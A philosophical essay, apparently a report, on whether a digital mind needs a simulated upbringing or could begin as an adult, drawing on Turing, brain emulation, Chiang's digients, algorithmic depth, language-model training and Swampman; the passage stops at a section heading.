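# Whether digital minds need a childhood or can start as adults

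## What it means for a digital mind to start as an adult

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Human adults all began as infants, but a program starts in whatever state its makers load, so a digital mind could perhaps begin as the equivalent of a thirty-year-old, with a trade, a native language and memories. People who think about minds, brains and free will disagree about whether this is possible and what such a person would lack.

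Ruth, a hypothetical woman of thirty, lives in a simulated town, and her program began running this morning. When she woke, she knew where the coffee cups were. On her way to work she passed her old school and remembered the teacher who made her repeat a year of maths. Her makers never simulated that teacher, that year or a younger Ruth. Everything she remembered and knew how to do, including her way of walking, was already in the file they loaded. The question is what that file had to contain.

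### What an adult mind contains

In *Innocence Lost*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) imagines someone who wakes in their own bed with a replica of Napoleon's psychology in place of their own. His rough list of what is replaced, given in passing, includes memories, beliefs, desires, language skills and personality traits. A more detailed list is more useful for Ruth, because its items differ in how much they seem to depend on having lived.

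- Motor and perceptual skills: practised abilities to move and to make sense of what the senses take in, such as climbing stairs or telling a cup from its shadow.
- Language: the ability to understand and produce at least one tongue, with its grammar, vocabulary and accent.
- Semantic memory: general knowledge that carries no recollection of learning it, for instance that Paris is the capital of France.
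- Episodic memory: memory of particular events as lived through by oneself, such as the afternoon of the failed exam.
- Familiarity: the sense of having met a person, place or thing before, which can occur without recalling when.
- Attachments: lasting bonds to particular people and places, for which a close substitute will not do.
- Values: what Ruth cares about and would stand by on reflection, including the standards she applies to her own conduct.
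- A conception of herself: her idea of who she is, what she is like and how she came to be so.

Every adult in Ruth's town could have many of the same skills and much of the same general knowledge. *Exploring the Creation and Humanization of Digital Life* (2023) lists knowledge to inject into a digital being, from reflexes and dressing oneself to etiquette, mathematics and coping mechanisms, and nearly all of it would suit any adult of a given culture. The exam, the teacher and the feelings about both are specific to Ruth, and they have to fit together. If she remembers the teacher, the teacher's face should look familiar, and her belief that she is bad at maths should be connected to that year.

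### Four ways to reach an adult state

A little notation helps here. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a system by its state $x(t)$ at a given moment and a rule $f$ that takes the state and the current inputs $I$ to the next state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$$

For a brain, the state would include which neurons connect and how strongly, and the rule would cover how cells respond and how connections change. Starting a mind means choosing the initial state $x(0)$ and then applying the rule.

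One way to create Ruth is to start with the state of a newborn and run it through a whole simulated upbringing, in which a body, carers and a school supply the inputs. She would then really have failed the exam, inside the simulation. Alan Turing proposed something close to this for machines in 1950, in a paper that *Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reprints in part. He divided an adult mind into its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and suggested writing a program for the child's mind and then teaching it.

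Another way is to copy an existing adult. Sandberg and Bostrom describe whole brain emulation as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They hypothesize that engineers would need a complete enough record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another, but would not need to understand the brain as a whole. The engineers could then copy the memory of the exam without knowing where in the brain it is.

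The result would immediately be an adult. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) contrast the instant copying of "a fully-fledged mind" with the nine months humans need to produce a baby, and describe some of the minds that could result as psychologically mature but chronologically young. They caution that an exact copy might count as another instance of the person copied rather than a new person. In that case, Ruth would have to differ in some way from the woman in the scanner to be a new person.

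No one can yet emulate an adult human brain on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but found no method that records individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once. When Google's researchers announced a map of the whole male fruit fly brain in *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, they said a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons was still out of reach. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, estimates that the first human brain on a computer is a few decades away.

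A maker could also build Ruth from a template, a general adult mind to which the maker adds an individual's details. This template matches one level of Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria, the "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without matching any particular brain. An individual emulation, by contrast, keeps most of one brain's memories and skills. To turn the generic mind into Ruth, the maker would have to add her school, her accent and her grudge against the teacher. That requires knowing what a memory of an exam looks like in a network of neurons, which a maker who copies a brain doesn't need to know. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring a brain's function from its structure an unsolved challenge, and adding a memory looks harder than reading one.

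Lastly, a maker could edit an existing mind, for example by changing a copied accountant's name, school and brother. The engineering resembles template work, except that the maker must also find and remove the old material. The ethics differ because there was already a person there. The boundary between building and editing is also not sharp. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a digital couple who have a child by combining their two minds into a hybrid. The child gains rights as it ages, so it still grows up, but the idea of a hybrid doesn't seem to require that.

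Any of these is easy to confuse with a simpler imitation, such as the language model trained on someone's diary that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the stored trace or report that there was none. A Ruth built from a template fits neither description. She has a stored trace of the exam and retrieves it as anyone would, but no actual exam produced it.

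In the formula, the next state depends only on the present state and the inputs. If a raised Ruth and a constructed Ruth were in the same state this morning and received the same inputs, they would behave alike all day, apart from noise. A childhood can therefore influence what she does only through what it left in her present state, $x$.

### Three things that "needs a childhood" can mean

The claim that a digital mind needs a childhood may be constitutive, meaning that without a childhood there would be no mind, or at least no thoughts. On this view, the constructed Ruth might say the right words about her school, but they would refer to nothing because nothing in her past connects them to any school. Better engineering would not help her, because it could change only her present state, and she lacks the right history. Philosophers usually test this claim on Swampman, Donald Davidson's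 imagined duplicate of himself, formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

The claim can instead be practical. An adult state without a childhood may be possible, but no maker could find it except by starting with an infant and letting it grow. Turing's reasons were practical in this sense. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that something so simple would be easy to program. The rest would be teaching, which he guessed would take about as much work as for a human child. Unlike the constitutive claim, the practical claim would be refuted if new technology let someone make even one working Ruth without starting from an infant.

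The claim may instead be moral, about what the result would be worth or what it could be responsible for. A Ruth with no past of her own might think and feel as we do and yet not be responsible for her character, or her love for her brother might not be authentically hers. This claim assumes that the constitutive claim is false, since someone has to exist in order to lack responsibility.

The moral claim is separate from the claim that Ruth would matter less. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two beings that function alike and experience alike have equal moral status, however each was made. They allow for possible exceptions, such as theories on which a being's relationships help determine its status. Someone who accepts the principle without exceptions can still ask whether Ruth's values are her own, because the principle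 covers what others owe her but not what she can take credit or blame for.

### Lived time and clock time

People sometimes put the demand for a childhood as a demand that a mind be "formed in real time". The phrase is slippery. Taken literally it means that twenty years of growing up take twenty years on the wall, and for a digital mind this is almost certainly false. Subjective time, which is time as the simulated mind lives it, can run faster or slower than the clock outside. Bostrom and Shulman take it to be proportional to the speed of computation, so that the same computation run in half the time gives the same experience. With a speed-up of $s$,

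$$\text{clock time} = \frac{\text{subjective time}}{s}$$

Twenty subjective years are about 7,305 days. At 1,000 times normal speed they take 7.3 days. Shulman and Bostrom think speed-ups of thousands likely for humanlike digital minds, given enough hardware, and millions possible; at a million the same childhood would be over in ten and a half minutes. (One limit is easy to miss: if living humans outside the computer are to do the parenting, the child can't run much faster than they can answer it.)

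Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. If so, running a digital mind faster shortens its childhood without making it much cheaper, because twenty years of growing up takes about the same amount of computing whether it is done in a week or a decade. A maker in a hurry can pay for enough hardware to finish the childhood quickly, but one short of money has a reason to skip it, or to pay for it once and copy the resulting mind.

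A weaker reading of "real time" is that the process has to go step by step. Each state in the formula is an input to the next, and there may be no shortcut from the first to the last. A childhood run at a thousand times normal speed meets this requirement because it leaves out no steps. But a process that isn't a childhood might meet it too. An engineer could slowly adjust a template through a billion small corrections, each depending on the one before, until it answered as a woman of thirty would. The process wouldn't have to include any of the events of a girl's life, such as sitting an exam.

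People disagree about whether the steps have to be lived, and by whom. Fast-forwarding shortens only the makers' wait. If running the program produces experience at all, the Ruth whose twenty years were run in seven days lived through all of them, and dull afternoons felt as long to her as to anyone.

### The working assumption and the three views

These questions arise only if a suitable program could be conscious, which is the working assumption here. Bostrom and Shulman state it as substrate-independence, the claim that conscious states depend on the right computational structures and processes, which either neurons or silicon could implement. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and the philosopher John Searle argued that formal symbol manipulation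 is not enough for understanding. Kanai and Ma (2026) recount in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that defenders of integrated information theory also reject substrate-independence, because they tie consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, which a computer can lack even while it perfectly simulates another system's function.

The word "suitable" matters here because Kanai and Ma claim only that, if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organisation, a computer that really has that organisation is conscious too. They do not hold that every simulation of a brain would be conscious. A giant table listing what Ruth would say in every situation, for example, would lack that organisation.

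The assumption that a computer system could have subjective experience is credible but contestable. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and the median estimate of the probability that such systems are possible in principle was 90 percent. The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of subjective experience. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already took digital minds seriously.

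Given that assumption, there are three main views about Ruth. On the first, a mind has to be raised, and her abilities, thoughts and values can only come from her own experience, so a program that began this morning cannot be the woman it appears to be. On the second, the right adult brain state is enough, so anything in Ruth's state has Ruth's mind, whether that state came from thirty years of living or from a file loaded this morning. On the third, a past lived by others can stand in for a childhood. Somebody must have lived through the experiences an adult mind comes from, but it need not have been Ruth, and her makers can copy or adapt what those other lives left behind.

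## The view that a mind has to be raised

The view that Ruth could only have become a thirty-year-old by growing up has a mild version and a strict one. In 1950 Turing recommended raising a machine because he expected it to save work, which leaves room for a constructed Ruth. Sixty years later, a character created by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang concludes that there is no other way. This stricter argument rules out a constructed Ruth, and it depends on a phrase from mathematics whose meaning is precise enough to test.

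### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) came to the idea through a piece of arithmetic. He wanted a program that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and he guessed that it would need at most about $10^9$ binary digits of storage, half of what he put down for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At the time he was writing about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce

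$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, which is roughly the amount he wanted. They might finish the job, he wrote, if nothing went into the wastepaper basket. He added: "Some more expeditious method seems desirable."

Turing had a way to write the adult mind directly, but it would take 3,000 person-years, so he looked for a method that needed less work. Programmers who write the adult mind have to put in by hand everything that its state at birth, its education and its other experience would have produced. If they write only the newborn mind, which Turing hoped would be simple, the rest comes from teaching and other experience.

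Turing expected the teaching to take about as much work as a human child needs. He gave no figure, but a private tutor working full time for twenty years would put in roughly twenty person-years, less than one percent of the 3,000 needed to write one adult mind by hand. Those 3,000 person-years would cover 150 complete upbringings. Some of those would be wasted, since Turing didn't think anyone would find a good child machine on the first try. An experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can aim the next change at it.

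Turing had in mind an education quite unlike a human childhood. The machine might have no legs or eyes, but he cited Helen Keller as evidence that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough, because a pupil who learns only from them receives at most one piece of information from each. His example was a child trying to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The teacher needed another channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders and stating facts. Turing reported that he had taught one simple child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

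Turing's argument for starting with a child's mind is that it takes less work. This depends on the newborn's brain being simple, and if it has a lot of built-in mechanism, the approach saves less work. The argument also depends on how much work the alternative takes, which for Turing meant sixty people programming an adult mind by hand. Makers who copy a scanned adult brain don't have to write that program, so his argument gives them no reason to start with an infant.

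Some researchers took Turing's advice. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston 2023) traces a line of programs from Turing's proposal through the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children begin with a very basic mental structure and build everything else on it in stages. One of the best-known programs, by Gary Drescher, learned small units made of a context, an action and a result, such as "the hand is here, I move it back, now the hand is there." Drescher concentrated on the first five of Piaget's six steps for the first two years of life, and presumed that the same mechanism would carry on into later stages. Another program, called Jean, learned in a simulated playpen. Much of what these early systems learned is what babies learn, such as where their limbs are and what happens when they push something. Turing hoped that education would more or less take over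 once somebody had written the child program. That looks optimistic given these results, though they don't show that the approach has to fail.

### Ana, Jax and the company that wanted a finished mind

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Chiang (2010) imagines digients, software animals that live in a virtual world and can learn. A newly started digient knows practically nothing. Its makers first run it at high speed in a "hothouse", where it spends a few subjective months learning to see and move its limbs while about a week passes outside. Then they slow it to real time so people can teach it to talk.

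Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains digients for a company called Blue Gamma and adopts one of them, Jax, when the company fails. Years later, almost everyone leaves the virtual world where Jax lives, and his software can't run on the platform that replaced it. Rewriting the software would cost far more than the twenty or so remaining owners can pay. Ana turns to Exponential Appliances, a maker of household robots, whose research division hopes for an artificial intellect that starts out fully grown.

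The two researchers who come to look at the digients enjoy the visit but turn her down. Brauer once owned a copy of the infant Jax and lost interest after a year. He thinks Exponential would have to pay for generations of pupils before it got a genius. Pearson objects that Jax has learned to think of himself as a person, so he would be an employee, and the company wants products.

During the meeting Ana decides that what Exponential wants cannot exist. She thinks Jax got the qualities the company is after from his years with her. He can navigate the real world, solve new problems creatively, and be trusted with an important decision. She believes that the common sense gained from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". She grants that anyone could take a snapshot of a grown digient and copy it without limit, but each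 copy would still have lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect for it, which Exponential can't give.

The twenty years she calls for can't mean calendar years, because in the same meeting she suggests that a large enough society of digients could run at hothouse speed without human help. Privately, she doubts that it would produce the genius she is promising. She does insist that somebody has to live through those years, at whatever speed.

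Chiang's story also includes several experiments. Researchers copy digients that can read, leave them on islands full of books and educational software, and run them at high speed. The digients form loose bands, treat everything as a toy and gradually lose what they knew. Ana's colleague Derek concludes that a mind needs cultivation by other minds, and he compares the digients to feral children. A rival firm then breeds digients that will study alone with tutoring software. These do better than Jax's kind on mathematics tests, but one puzzle-solver wants only more puzzles, and a gifted personal assistant named Andro will work only for the man who trained him. That man spends several years raising an Andro who will work for anyone, and his company then sells hundreds of thousands of copies.

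Chiang chose how his fictional experiments turn out, so they aren't evidence for this view, but they do make it clearer. Even in his story, most working Andros are never raised after being switched on, because one upbringing serves for all of them.

*The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article about the novella, reads it as a story in which knowledge and experience accumulate gradually in everyday life. That reading concerns time, whereas Ana's phrase, taken as mathematics, concerns length.

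### What "incompressible" means

Any digital mind's state can be written as a string of bits, since it is a file. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string $s$ as the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer $U$ print it:

$$K(s) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = s\}$$

Here $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. Using a different universal computer changes $K$ by no more than a fixed constant. The string "01" repeated a thousand times has low complexity, because the program needs only the pattern and the number of repeats. A string of coin tosses has no pattern, so the shortest program is the word "print" followed by the entire string. Mathematicians call such a string incompressible.

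Taken literally, then, Ana's claim would be that no file much shorter than Jax could produce Jax. That may matter for storage, but it has no bearing on how long the first Jax took to make, and it doesn't hinder copying. A program that stores Jax in full and prints him out is about as long as Jax and finishes as soon as it has written him out.

Incompressibility is also too common to be what Ana values. Zwirn and Delahaye show this with a counting argument. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$ but fewer than $2^{n-p}$ programs shorter than $n-p$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in $2^p$ has a description more than $p$ bits shorter than itself. With $p = 10$, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Nearly every string is therefore incompressible noise. An hour of radio static is as incompressible as any hour of Jax's life, but nobody learns anything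 from it.

Nor is a grown mind likely to be incompressible. In the notation used for Ruth, her state after $T$ steps follows from her newborn state $x(0)$, the rule $f$ and the inputs $I$ she received along the way. A program could rerun her life from those ingredients, which gives an upper limit:

$$K(x(T)) \le K(x(0)) + K(f) + K(I_0, \dots, I_{T-1}) + c$$

(The inputs include any random noise in her brain, and $c$ is a small constant.) The limit is loose, because people forget most of what reaches their senses and keep mostly regularities. A child who has dropped enough cups expects the next one to fall without having stored a thousand separate falls. Common sense is largely compressed experience, which is nearly the opposite of what Ana says.

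### Slow to make, quick to copy

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that fits her thought much better. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reproduces the abstract of his 1988 paper, in which he defines an object's logical depth as the time a universal computer needs to generate it from a random input. The random input plays the part of a description with no slack left in it. In an earlier, tentative version, which *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) sets out, depth depends on a margin of $s$ bits:

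$$D_s(x) = \min\{\,t(p) : U(p) = x,\ \ell(p) \le K(x) + s\,\}$$

The depth of $x$ is the running time $t(p)$ of the fastest program $p$ that prints $x$ and is at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest program that does.

Bennett's example uses the number $2^{136}+1$, which is shallow because it has a short description and is quick to compute from it. A random number of similar size has no short description, so a program just prints it, which makes it shallow too. Like $2^{136}+1$ itself, its largest prime factor has a short description, but computing the factor's digits means factoring, which is slow. (A modern computer factors this number without trouble, but the time needed climbs steeply for bigger numbers.) Once somebody has the digits, anyone can easily copy them.

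The limit on program length excludes copying. Without it, "print $x$" would count for every $x$, and nothing would be deep. Zwirn and Delahaye also describe the depth of one string relative to another, which is the time needed to compute the first when the second is already available. An adult mind may be very deep on its own, but it has almost no depth relative to a saved file of the same adult, because the computer only has to copy the file.

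Bennett proved a slow-growth law: no deterministic process can quickly turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a random process has only a small chance of doing so quickly, though either can do it given time. Bennett (1994) gives the example of bacteria, which multiply fast in a flask once someone adds the first one, whereas complexity of that kind arises only slowly without a seed. He wanted a measure that separates a system merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has already happened, which is roughly how a newborn differs from a thirty-year-old.

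If adult minds are deep, Ana is right about the first one, because no method could quickly turn a blank file into a working adult. She is also right that snapshots require few resources, and the two beliefs no longer conflict.

Computational irreducibility sounds like it would support her more directly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram used the term for systems whose state after $n$ steps can only be found by running all $n$ steps. Zwirn and Delahaye argue that this definition is too strict. One program could compute a slightly altered version of every step, and a second could correct the final result. Together they would avoid the system's exact path without finding a meaningful shortcut. Under Zwirn and Delahaye's revised definition, no computation reaches the $n$th state faster than the simulation does, as Wolfram's intuition suggested.

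Childhood could well be irreducible in this sense. If so, no formula will predict how a particular girl turns out at thirty, and the only way to find out is to run her. But Ruth's makers need only some adult who works, whether or not a particular girl would have become that adult. Irreducibility also concerns methods that cover every $n$, and Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for any single finite result the fastest program is always of the form "print it". Depth is more useful to Ana because the slow-growth law covers every route to a deep object, including routes that bypass the girl.

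The claim that adult minds are deep is a conjecture. Zwirn and Delahaye note that there is no general procedure for computing either depth or Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody could measure the depth of Ruth's mind. Her memories probably vary in depth. The colour of her teacher's coat on the day of the exam can't be derived from anything simpler, so a description of Ruth has to list it. Details like that are incompressible but shallow, and a maker could choose them at random. Her sense of how a conversation is going, or of whether a shelf will hold, is a better candidate for depth. As far as this mathematics goes, her ordinary competence would take more computation to produce than the particulars of her past.

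Bennett's measure also counts machine steps regardless of what they compute. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he explains that he was looking for the evidence of a "nontrivial causal history" inside organised natural objects. A deep Ruth would contain evidence that a long computation took place somewhere, but it could have been her childhood, somebody else's, or an automatic search that nobody lived through. Some of it must have been evolution, which took place before any newborn arrived. Depth therefore supports the claim of "no shortcuts" but not that of "no other teacher".

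### Language models as a test

Exponential sought an example of a mind that solves hard problems and that nobody had to raise. The language models of late 2026 come fairly close to meeting the first condition. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. They reached this level after months of training from random settings, without anyone spending twenty years raising them.

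Ana's conclusion hasn't held up as a claim about time. People can assemble a very large collection of heuristics in well under twenty years, and those heuristics transfer to problems that nobody has solved before. This doesn't contradict the slow-growth law, because training is an enormous computation that a great many chips complete in a short time.

A defender of Ana can reasonably reply that the models learned from text that people wrote from experience. A model that has read millions of accounts of illness, lawsuits, failed recipes and broken software has drawn on more human experience than any one person could gather. On this view, the models still learned from experience, and training could take months because other people had already spent years gaining that experience. I think this reply supports Ana's view that a mind needs experience but gives up her view that each mind has to spend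 years gaining its own.

The view that a mind has to be raised is right that know-how has to come from somebody's contact with the world, but that contact doesn't have to be the mind's own. This second point matters more for Ruth, because her makers could also draw on what other people lived through.

The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, defends more of Ana's position. She points out that engineers speak of training models rather than teaching them, and she compares the process to an old-fashioned schoolroom where the pupil answers questions and gets a rap on the knuckles for mistakes. Digients, by contrast, handle objects and live among people. She argues that a word like "cup" has to be grounded in something like drinking from one, and that statistics about the world can't replace experience of it. Stinson was writing about models of GPT-4's generation, which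 she thought were recombining old content without generating original thoughts. AI proofs of open problems have since made that judgment outdated, but they don't refute her point about grounding, which concerns what a system understands rather than what it can produce. That point counts for less against Ruth than against a chatbot, because Ruth has a simulated body and has drunk from a cup.

The models have the qualities Ana lists to varying degrees. They are clearly creative with new problems, at least in mathematics and programming. They handle text and software well, but skill with a code base is poor evidence of skill in a kitchen. Their judgment is more doubtful. People do give these systems important work, but the methods for aligning them with human intentions are still imperfect, and a system that can prove a theorem may still be a bad choice for deciding whether to evacuate a building.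 Ana would say that an upbringing should make a difference here, but the problem could equally be a fault in the training that better methods would fix.

Whether the training itself counts as a childhood depends on the definition. If a childhood is any long process that makes an incapable system capable, the models had one. In this report, it means a period in which a mind gains its mature abilities, knowledge and values through its own experience, and most of the training doesn't fit that definition. The training text describes events in other people's lives, and it usually arrives in shuffled order, so nothing in the model's history corresponds to being younger and then older. Developers add a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards. This is closer to experience of its own, since what happens depends on what the model did. Whether the models experience anything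 at all is a separate, open question. If they don't, they are examples of adult-level skill without a childhood, but they aren't examples of adult minds.

### Raising a language model

Some computer scientists want to make training more like an upbringing. Developers usually train a model first to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast and mixed body of text, and only then train it to behave well. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) say they think this order leaves the model's values superficial, so that users can bypass them with a clever prompt. They propose rewriting the training text so that the model learns values along with everything else.

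The rewritten text would have a single first-person narrator. A model would receive the narrator's account of sitting down to read *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. Facts would appear in scenes, such as one in which a kind grandfather teaches the narrator about sustainable forestry and also talks about stewardship. The narrator would take part in conversations as a pupil, friend or family member. The material would run from simple to difficult, with definitions of honesty early on, historical cases of corruption later and hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine towards the end. All of it would reflect the chosen values from the first token. Aydin and colleagues expect that a model trained this way would find it harder to use its skills against its values, because it would have acquired both through the same narrator.

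They offer this as a sketch and report no experiment. An existing model would do the rewriting, since there is too much text for human staff. They admit that a raised model might be harder to adapt to other purposes, and that raising might well not solve the alignment problem by itself, in which case it would be an extra layer of protection. They claim only that development is useful, and don't say that a model without it would lack a mind or couldn't have good values. They also leave open whether the "I" would be a genuine person or only a stable simulation of one.

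But their proposal is an odd kind of upbringing. Another model writes both the grandfather's lines and the grandchild's replies, and the model being raised learns to predict them. It chooses nothing in the scene, and nobody talks or responds to it. This grandfather has about the same standing as Ruth's maths teacher, whom her makers never simulated. If model raising worked, it would be evidence that a well-written past can partly substitute for a lived one, which is not what Ana had in mind.

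Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, connect model raising explicitly to Turing and add rules that a computer can check. They worry that values absorbed from stories are hard to inspect. In their scheme the developer writes down an ethical model

$$\mathcal{E} = \{(P_i, \pi_i, h_i)\}$$

in which each $P_i$ is a property such as truthfulness, $\pi_i$ is its priority, and $h_i$ marks whether it is a strict rule. A program then compares possible actions. It rejects an action that breaks a strict rule if some alternative doesn't. Otherwise it starts at the highest priority, counts the properties each action violates there, and moves down until the counts differ. In one of their examples an attacker asks where a person is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life, at priority 100, and lying violates truthfulness, at priority 50, so the program prefers the lie and records that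 it was a lie. If two actions tie all the way down, the program reports that the ethical model can't decide between them.

The mind is meant to be raised by feeding these results back into its training. Comparisons would become training examples, and ties would go to a human teacher or become harder lessons. Drechsler and Plump have built the part that compares actions and have only outlined the rest. Their guarantees also depend on someone describing each situation correctly, because the program will approve a manipulative act if it is labeled "not manipulative".

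They are less insistent than Ana that a mind has to be raised. They don't think AI has to imitate children literally, and they take from Turing the idea that intelligence can be seen as the outcome of a structured process of development. One part of their own design, the table of properties and priorities, doesn't need even that process. It works the first time someone runs the program, and a developer could load it into a finished adult as easily as into a beginner.

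## The view that the right adult brain state is enough

The second main view about Ruth is that growing up matters only for the brain state it leaves behind. On this view, if a developer can load a table of priorities into a finished adult, the developer may be able to load the rest of the adult the same way.

### The argument from the present state

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

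- What Ruth does and feels next depends only on her present state and on what is reaching her senses.
- Her past can affect what happens next only through the traces it left in that state.
- So if another state contains the same traces, it gives rise to the same mind, however the traces got there.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks the raised Ruth to add two prices, and she tenses up. The exam changed some connections in her brain years ago, and those connections now make her tense. The constructed Ruth has the same connections because an engineer wrote them into a file, so the question makes her tense too.

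For behaviour this is hard to dispute, because it follows from the formula for Ruth's next state. The formula doesn't cover feelings, so that part of the argument needs a theory of consciousness. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers defends the principle that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, down to a fine enough level of detail, has experiences of exactly the same quality. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because Chalmers's sleeping twin could share his organisation without sharing his experiences. The principle applies regardless of how a system came to be organised, so if the principle is true, the constructed Ruth's unease feels just like the raised Ruth's.

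Chalmers acknowledges that many people reject the principle. Even someone who accepts it has to decide what it takes for a computer to have the right organisation. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, suggests that a computer might implement the right organisation in the wrong way, perhaps because of some features of current hardware and programming. If so, the constructed Ruth might feel nothing. But a Ruth who had grown up on the same computer would have the same problem, so Shiller's worry is no reason to start with an infant.

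Bertrand Russell questioned the premise about traces in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Bernecker (2001) explains that philosophers posit memory traces because they assume that one mental event can cause a much later one only through an unbroken chain of events. Russell thought the physiological evidence for traces was still inconclusive, so he described an alternative, "mnemic causation", in which a past experience acts directly across the gap in time. On this account, a burnt child fears fire because of the earlier burn together with the sight of the flames, and the child's brain does not need to contain a trace of the burn. Two children with identical brains could then react differently to a fire because only one of them had been burnt before.

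If human brains worked like that, the argument would fail for humans but still hold for Ruth. A computer calculates her next state from its memory and its input, so an event that left nothing in memory can't change the result.

### A world that began five minutes ago

The same book contains the best-known illustration of the view. Russell pointed out that the world could, logically, have come into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it was then, with inhabitants who all seem to remember a past that never happened. He reasoned that events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so whatever happens in someone who remembers a breakfast could happen even if there had been no breakfast. He used the example to separate the act of remembering, which happens now, from the event remembered, and didn't consider it a serious possibility.

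Russell's hypothesis is close to a literal description of what happened to Ruth this morning. Both cases assume that everything that makes up a memory is present when it is remembered. But Russell could simply stipulate his five-minute-old world, while Ruth's makers have to find the right state among an enormous number of wrong ones. Where they would get a coherent false past is a separate problem.

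Russell also held that a memory is true or false because of what happened in the past. Ruth's memory of repeating a year of maths may feel just like a true memory, but it is still false. Someone who thinks the brain state is enough can accept this. They claim only that she has the same mind as the raised Ruth, and two people with the same mind can differ in how many of their beliefs are true.

### Swampman and the causes of thought

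Donald Davidson's objection is more radical. It questions whether the right brain state is enough for a belief to be about anything, and a belief has to be about something before it can be false. In his 1987 thought experiment, lightning destroys Davidson and by chance creates an exact physical duplicate of him, Swampman. Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference. Davidson argued that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them. He also argued that it doesn't mean anything by "house", because it never learned the word in circumstances that could give it a meaning. He didn't see how it could have any thoughts at all.

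Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of skin can be in the same condition, but if the sun damaged only one of them, only that one is sunburnt, and a doctor can't tell which by examining the skin. Similarly, he thought, two people can be physically identical while only one of them is thinking about the moon. In the most basic cases, a thought is about the moon because sightings of the moon have regularly caused it. He accepted that someone could learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon, as long as their language as a whole rested on some direct contact with things.

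Davidson could therefore accept everything in the argument about Ruth's behaviour and still reject its conclusion. The traces would explain everything she does in the shop, but they wouldn't be traces of an exam, just as a burn from a lamp isn't a sunburn.

Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, first published in 1996, distinguishes Swampman's missing personal past, or ontogeny, from his missing evolutionary past, or phylogeny. Davidson was concerned with the first. Millikan had already argued in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, mainly because it would have no evolutionary past. Natural selection gave human brains the function of forming beliefs and removing contradictions among them, but Swampman's brain has no such function. Unless an observer supplies a purpose, she says, making good cannibal soup is as much its function as thinking is, so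 no use of it is correct or mistaken. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore doesn't think.

She also argues that reference, meaning which thing a thought is about, needs a personal past. This argument is more relevant to Ruth, because it addresses an obvious reply, that her thought of her brother is about him simply because he is the man who sets it off. The trouble is that the wrong person can set off a thought. Millikan imagines Swampman mistaking his wife's sister for his wife in the garden and never finding out. If we instead count everyone who *would* set the thought off in other circumstances, we include far too many people. A lookalike in Australia would set off Ruth's thought if he moved to her town, and her brother wouldn't if he wore a good enough disguise.

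To exclude these cases, someone has to specify the normal conditions for having the thought. Millikan doesn't think anyone can do this without looking at how the person acquired the thought. She has learned, for example, to tell beeches from elms by sight at some distance, but she is worse at telling elms from ashes. Someone with a different past would have different normal conditions. If Millikan is right, a complete file of Ruth's brain and a complete map of her town would not be enough to determine whom Ruth is thinking about.

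### Why the doubt can extend to experience

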